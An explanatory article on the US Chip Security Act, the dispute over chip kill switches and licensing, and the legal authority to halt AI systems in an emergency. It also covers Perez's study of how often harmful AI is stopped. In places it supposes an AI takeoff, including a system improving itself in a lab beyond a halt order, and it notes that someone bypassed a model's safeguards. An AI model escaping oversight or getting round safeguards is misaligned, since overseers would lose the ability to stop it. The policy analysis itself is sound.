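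## Public record: the Chip Security Act and the dispute over kill switches

A government that wanted to license chips would first need to know who has them. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require companies that export AI chips to keep track of them. The act would not give anyone a way to switch a chip off. Since July 2025, its drafts have included a clause that supporters describe as a ban on kill switches, but the clause is weaker than a ban.

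### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a week later. Cotton's bill identifies the chips it covers by the Commerce Department's export-control codes, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Companies often need an export license to ship these products. This legal permission is unrelated to the chip licenses that a processor would check for itself.

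Under Cotton's version, Commerce would have had 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before it left the country or changed hands abroad. By the same deadline, companies with export licenses would have had to start reporting credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering.

Cotton's version also came closest to an off-switch. It would have given Commerce and the Defense Department a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include slowing or disabling them. Commerce would have had to require any mechanism it judged appropriate on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. An off-switch could have become compulsory on those chips about three years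 after enactment, without another vote in Congress.

Later drafts removed that route and gave companies more time.

| Version | What exporters must be able to show | Deadline | Does the study name disabling smuggled chips? | Kill-switch clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Where the chip is | 180 days | Yes | No |
| House drafts, July and August 2025 | Where the chip is | 1 year | No, by August | Yes |
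| House amendment, June 2026 | Whether the chip has gone to a country of concern | 1 year | No | Yes |

Huizenga wrote the latest of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defense bill. Commerce would start studying possible mechanisms on the day the law took effect, report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. If the president signed the law at the end of December 2026, the final rules would be due at the end of 2027. The countries of concern are China and others under a US arms embargo, plus any that Commerce adds.

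Companies could meet the requirement without putting anything on the chip. Acceptable mechanisms include regular on-site audits, sworn statements from an American company that keeps the chips under its own control, and timed replies to a landmark server. Commerce could also ask for different mechanisms in different regions, such as paperwork in Western Europe and software in Southeast Asia. Many of the tracked chips might therefore have no new software for an authorizer to build on.

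The duty to report missing chips also became weaker. Cotton's bill imposed it directly, while Huizenga's amendment lets Commerce decide whether to include such a duty in its final rule. Companies would also get a reasonable time to verify or repair a tracking mechanism before the duty applied. That makes sense for a broken network cable, but in an emergency it would give an owner who had deliberately disconnected chips some time before anyone had to tell the government.

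The amendment's most useful provision for halting AI development would let the Commerce Department keep a list of covered chips abroad, with the location and current user of each. The department could require anyone who designs, sells, guards or transfers the chips to supply this information. The list could include chips exported before the law, whereas the tracking requirement applies to an older chip only if someone moves or resells it. To keep the list accurate, officials would have to follow chips through several resales, which Nvidia says it struggles to do.

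The Chip Security Act's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power appears to be. The Commerce Department could also waive any requirement it thought unduly burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security interests. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and show that its other export powers had not solved the problem.

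Commerce would have to consider stronger mechanisms within two years and then every year for three more. But the amendment uses "may" where Cotton's bill used "shall", so Commerce could decline to require any of them. If the two years began at the end of 2026, the first review would be due at the end of 2028, and any resulting requirement could arrive as late as the end of 2030. That would be too late if AI is already automating long research projects by mid-2028.

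### What the kill-switch clause does

The clause appears under the heading "Rules of construction", which covers how to interpret a law. It bars reading the section as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing is also called region locking.

The earliest published draft with this wording appears to be the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) draft of July 15, 2025. The same wording is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from that August that still contains a note with a question about what record companies would have to keep. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment uses almost the same wording. Cotton's original bill has no such clause.

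Under the clause, the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one either. Commerce could still argue that some other law allows it to do so, and another item in the same list leaves its existing enforcement powers untouched. A judge might reject that argument because the mention of kill switches could suggest that Congress did not want them. The clause would probably discourage Commerce from trying, but it would not stop a chipmaker from adding a kill switch voluntarily or a later Congress from requiring one.

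The June 2026 wording bars reading the Chip Security Act as requiring a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The 2025 drafts ruled out any "hardware-based" check, which might have excluded checks that use the secret keys already fused into Nvidia's chips. The newer wording allows those checks, but the Act would still do nothing to bring into production the designs that researchers prefer, such as security blocks and sealed guarantee processors.

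### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which is not counted. However, FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, records "Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", and the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* gives the same figure. The count is probably right, because the tracker's entry is formatted like a congressional record of a roll call. The voice vote may have been on the amended text, which committees often approve before the final vote. Neither account mentions any opposition.

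Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. The Congressional Budget Office's official cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), confirms the date of the committee's decision but gives no vote count. It estimates that carrying out the bill would take the equivalent of ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

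That budget is small for a law on smuggling and very small for an agency that might have to act overnight. Staffing one desk around the clock takes a little over four people working 40-hour weeks. The ten people in the budget office's estimate could cover two desks, but only if they did none of the rule-writing, license processing and reporting that the estimate includes.

Few bills on export controls pass on their own, so supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets military policy. According to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a July 15 news report that the senator posted on his website, the Chip Security Act was going into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders put forward together. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of powerful chips to China, and the Match Act, which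 would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking House leaders to keep all three in the final bill.

By November the Democrats had won control of Congress. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate version already included the three bills and that the Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers without endorsing them. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described the Senate's ban on exporting powerful chips as still a proposed amendment on November 23, and noted that the version passed by the House had nothing comparable.

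On December 3, negotiators secured the last approval they needed to put the three bills into the defense bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave that approval after House and Senate leaders had agreed. Eastland's sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the bills had changed very little. As of December 4, Congress had neither released the final text nor voted on it. The Chip Security Act is likely to become law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but nobody outside the negotiations can yet confirm that the Act still contains the kill-switch clause.

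### The single point of failure

In an August 2025 Nvidia post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware," chief security officer David Reber argued that any built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will look for, and that hospitals, banks and other users would all be exposed to it. He compared kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and for which it planned to keep spare keys. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year, and the project collapsed. Reber also rejected the comparison with phones that can be wiped remotely, because phone owners decide whether to use that feature.

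Nvidia has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the history of similar protections supports much of what Reber wrote. Attackers have repeatedly broken parts of processors that were supposed to be secure, and thieves have stolen Nvidia's signing certificates. Reber's objection is strongest against a shutdown command, which an attacker could forge. Under licensing, a flaw in the chip's license check would let chips keep running when they should stop. This would weaken a halt but would not cut off lawful users such as hospitals, who could lose service if the authorizer failed.

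Nvidia also already has considerable concentrated power. It alone signs the firmware that its GPUs accept, so a thief with its key could sign an update that disabled them. But an owner can refuse an update and keep using the GPU, while a license is meant to remove that choice. Reber's distinction between features the owner controls and features someone else controls therefore still holds.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act can correctly reply to the post that the bill does not require a kill switch. Much of the criticism treats a tracking bill as if it were a shutdown bill. But this reply does not address whether off-switches are a good idea. Critics who see tracking as a first step also have some evidence, since Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, is planning a separate bill on operating licenses, and the clause in the Chip Security Act would not restrict it.

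Advocates of licensing answer Nvidia more directly by proposing to split the signing keys among several governments. That reduces the risk of theft and abuse but would not help if every chip had the same design mistake.

The disagreement over tracking has narrowed now that Nvidia requires some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that Nvidia promoted this software as a "new piece of technology" after its chief executive's Senate hearing in December. Nvidia has made no similar move on disabling chips.

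### Beijing and other buyers

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had backdoors. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits, and Washington had agreed to let sales resume only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips and said American experts had described location tracking and remote shutdown for Nvidia chips as mature technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

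Nobody has published evidence of an off-switch in the H20. American proposals were enough to prompt the regulator's questions, and the July 15 draft with the kill-switch clause, by then two weeks old, did not prevent them. This supports Nvidia's warning that talk of kill switches drives customers away, but only to a limited extent, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and had reason to discourage H20 purchases anyway. China also matters less to Nvidia now. Eastland reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

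Buyers in friendlier countries are the better test. Castro warned that they would fear a shutdown ordered from Washington, and the June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models offline gave them a reason to. The order did not affect chips, but any Malaysian ministry or German bank that had built services on those models lost them without a hearing because of a dispute between an American company and its government. A foreign buyer of licensed chips would face the same risk with hardware it owns.

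Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) compares new restrictions on chips to a 1998 measure that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Congress passed it after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. The author, who voted for the measure as a congressman, thinks new chip restrictions would drive customers away in the same way. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

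The satellite story is a better argument against off-switches than against tracking. Buyers have a lasting reason to look elsewhere if their chips need a foreign government's permission every week to keep working, which location tracking does not require. Huawei's figures are weaker evidence because they are for China, where American export rules and Beijing's own pressure already keep Nvidia out, so they do not show that buyers in other countries are leaving. Those buyers also have fewer alternatives than satellite customers had, since Huawei makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. A licensing requirement might therefore reduce Nvidia's sales only slightly in the short run, but it would give foreign governments a strong incentive to fund their own chips, which would be outside the scheme.

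The statements of purpose in both 2025 bills suggest that better tracking could let the United States allow larger shipments to more countries with less paperwork. The August 2025 draft also mentions faster export licensing for chips with stronger mechanisms. Offering similar benefits in return might persuade some governments to accept chip licenses, particularly if they held one of the signing keys.

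### Who could order a halt

An off-switch is useful in an emergency only if somebody has the legal right to use it. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that lawmakers pay too much attention to the switch and too little to that right. Perez wants any law on stopping a technology to settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree.

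He finds that no American law written for AI lets an official halt a system that is already running. Congress has passed no such law, and state AI laws mostly require companies to report or assess risks. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognizes the dangers of advanced AI but does not say who could order a shutdown, and it expressly avoids creating a permit system for new models.

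The US government took Anthropic's models offline anyway, through export controls. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis, and that it disclosed no specific national-security finding, only that someone had demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

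Export controls can therefore work within hours, but they do not cover everything that would have to stop to halt a takeoff. The June order concerned foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic could lawfully have kept running both for its American staff and training new models on the same chips. It shut down the public service only because it could not separate its users by nationality. An order of that kind would not stop an AI system from improving itself inside an American laboratory with only American employees present.

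Commerce has gone further with chips abroad. Kasanmascheff reports that under a rule effective November 19, 2026, an overseas data center can need a US export license before it starts using its existing chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. American export law can make it illegal to use an installed chip in a particular way. Commerce could presumably write a broader rule just as quickly in an emergency. Continuing to use the chips would then be illegal, but they would keep running until the owner obeyed or someone forced a shutdown.

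Two older emergency laws might reach further, though neither mentions AI chips. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, but only in response to a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, which would be hard to show after an accident at a Californian AI company. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. A lawyer could argue that a data center is such a facility, and the company would argue that it is not. To act within hours, a president would have to sign an order first and defend it in court later, which either law would at least allow.

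### The law on letting a license lapse

Licensing seems to avoid the need for an order, because the authorizer only has to stop signing, but it could still conflict with ordinary administrative law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, if the holder of a federal license for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old license generally remains valid until the agency decides. A chip with a dead-man's switch would stop when its allowance ran out, even though its owner still had legal permission to run it, and the owner could challenge this in court.

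The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and Huizenga's June 2026 amendment extends the exemption to the Chip Security Act. If Congress later put chip licenses under export control law, Commerce could refuse to renew licenses for exported chips without a lengthy procedure. A licensing scheme for chips inside the United States would need a separate legal basis, and Congress would have to write an emergency exception into it.

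Rules in other countries go little further. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, and that organizations using such a system suspend it if they have reason to think it dangerous. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. South Korea's provision for emergency shutdowns takes effect only when a government agency asks for one.

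Governments that shared the signing keys would also need new powers. Each would have to pass a law that allowed its officials to withhold a signature from both foreign and domestic owners and specified who could sue afterwards. If one country's courts ordered its officials to keep signing, the remaining governments could be one refusal short of the number needed to disable the chips.

### Settling it before the emergency

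Perez also tried to measure how often anybody stops an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models from rival companies applied rules fixed in advance to code about 1,400 cases from a public database of AI incidents, and he analyzed 1,213 of them. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of those. Where a stop would have been possible, legal authority was mostly what was missing for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, while the technical means were mostly missing for physical harms and for AI agents that act by themselves.

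These results rely on two language models' judgments of what could have happened, often based on press reports, and the database contains very few incidents that resemble a takeoff. They still complicate Perez's argument that stopping AI is above all a problem for law and institutions, because they suggest that the technical means to stop the autonomous systems that worry him most are missing. Hugging Face's security team, for example, needed no legal order to end the July attack on its systems.

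Machinery can also fail because nobody uses it. Perez describes an accident at a subway station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. The man died ten days later. A dead-man's switch is meant to prevent this by triggering a stop when nobody acts. But automatic renewal of licenses brings the problem back, because an official has to interrupt the renewal and may be waiting for somebody else to do it.

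Perez proposes assigning the duty in advance. He would require companies to stay able to stop an AI agent at every site where that is possible, give public authorities an emergency power over the infrastructure that AI runs on, and guarantee regulators access to the evidence they need. The US Federal Aviation Administration used a comparable emergency power in March 2019, when it grounded two models of the Boeing 737 Max three days after the second of two crashes. It did not need to control the planes remotely, because it already had the authority, it knew who operated each one, and the airlines obeyed.

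Three days was slow compared with a fast takeoff, even though the agency had another crash from five months earlier to guide it. An AI regulator could be faster only if the law let it intervene before harm occurred. For instance, the law might let it halt a cluster as soon as a developer lost track of what its agents were doing, without proof that they had attacked anyone. The Chip Security Act would give Commerce the list of owners, but only for chips abroad, and another law would have to grant the emergency power.

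Such a law would also need to cover how a halt ends. Access to Anthropic's models returned in stages, finishing on July 1, after the company trained a filter that blocked the method shown to bypass its safeguards. Perez finds that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to end a halt. Officials who cannot tell hospitals and allied governments when their chips will work again will hesitate to stop them, losing the hours that short licenses are meant to save.
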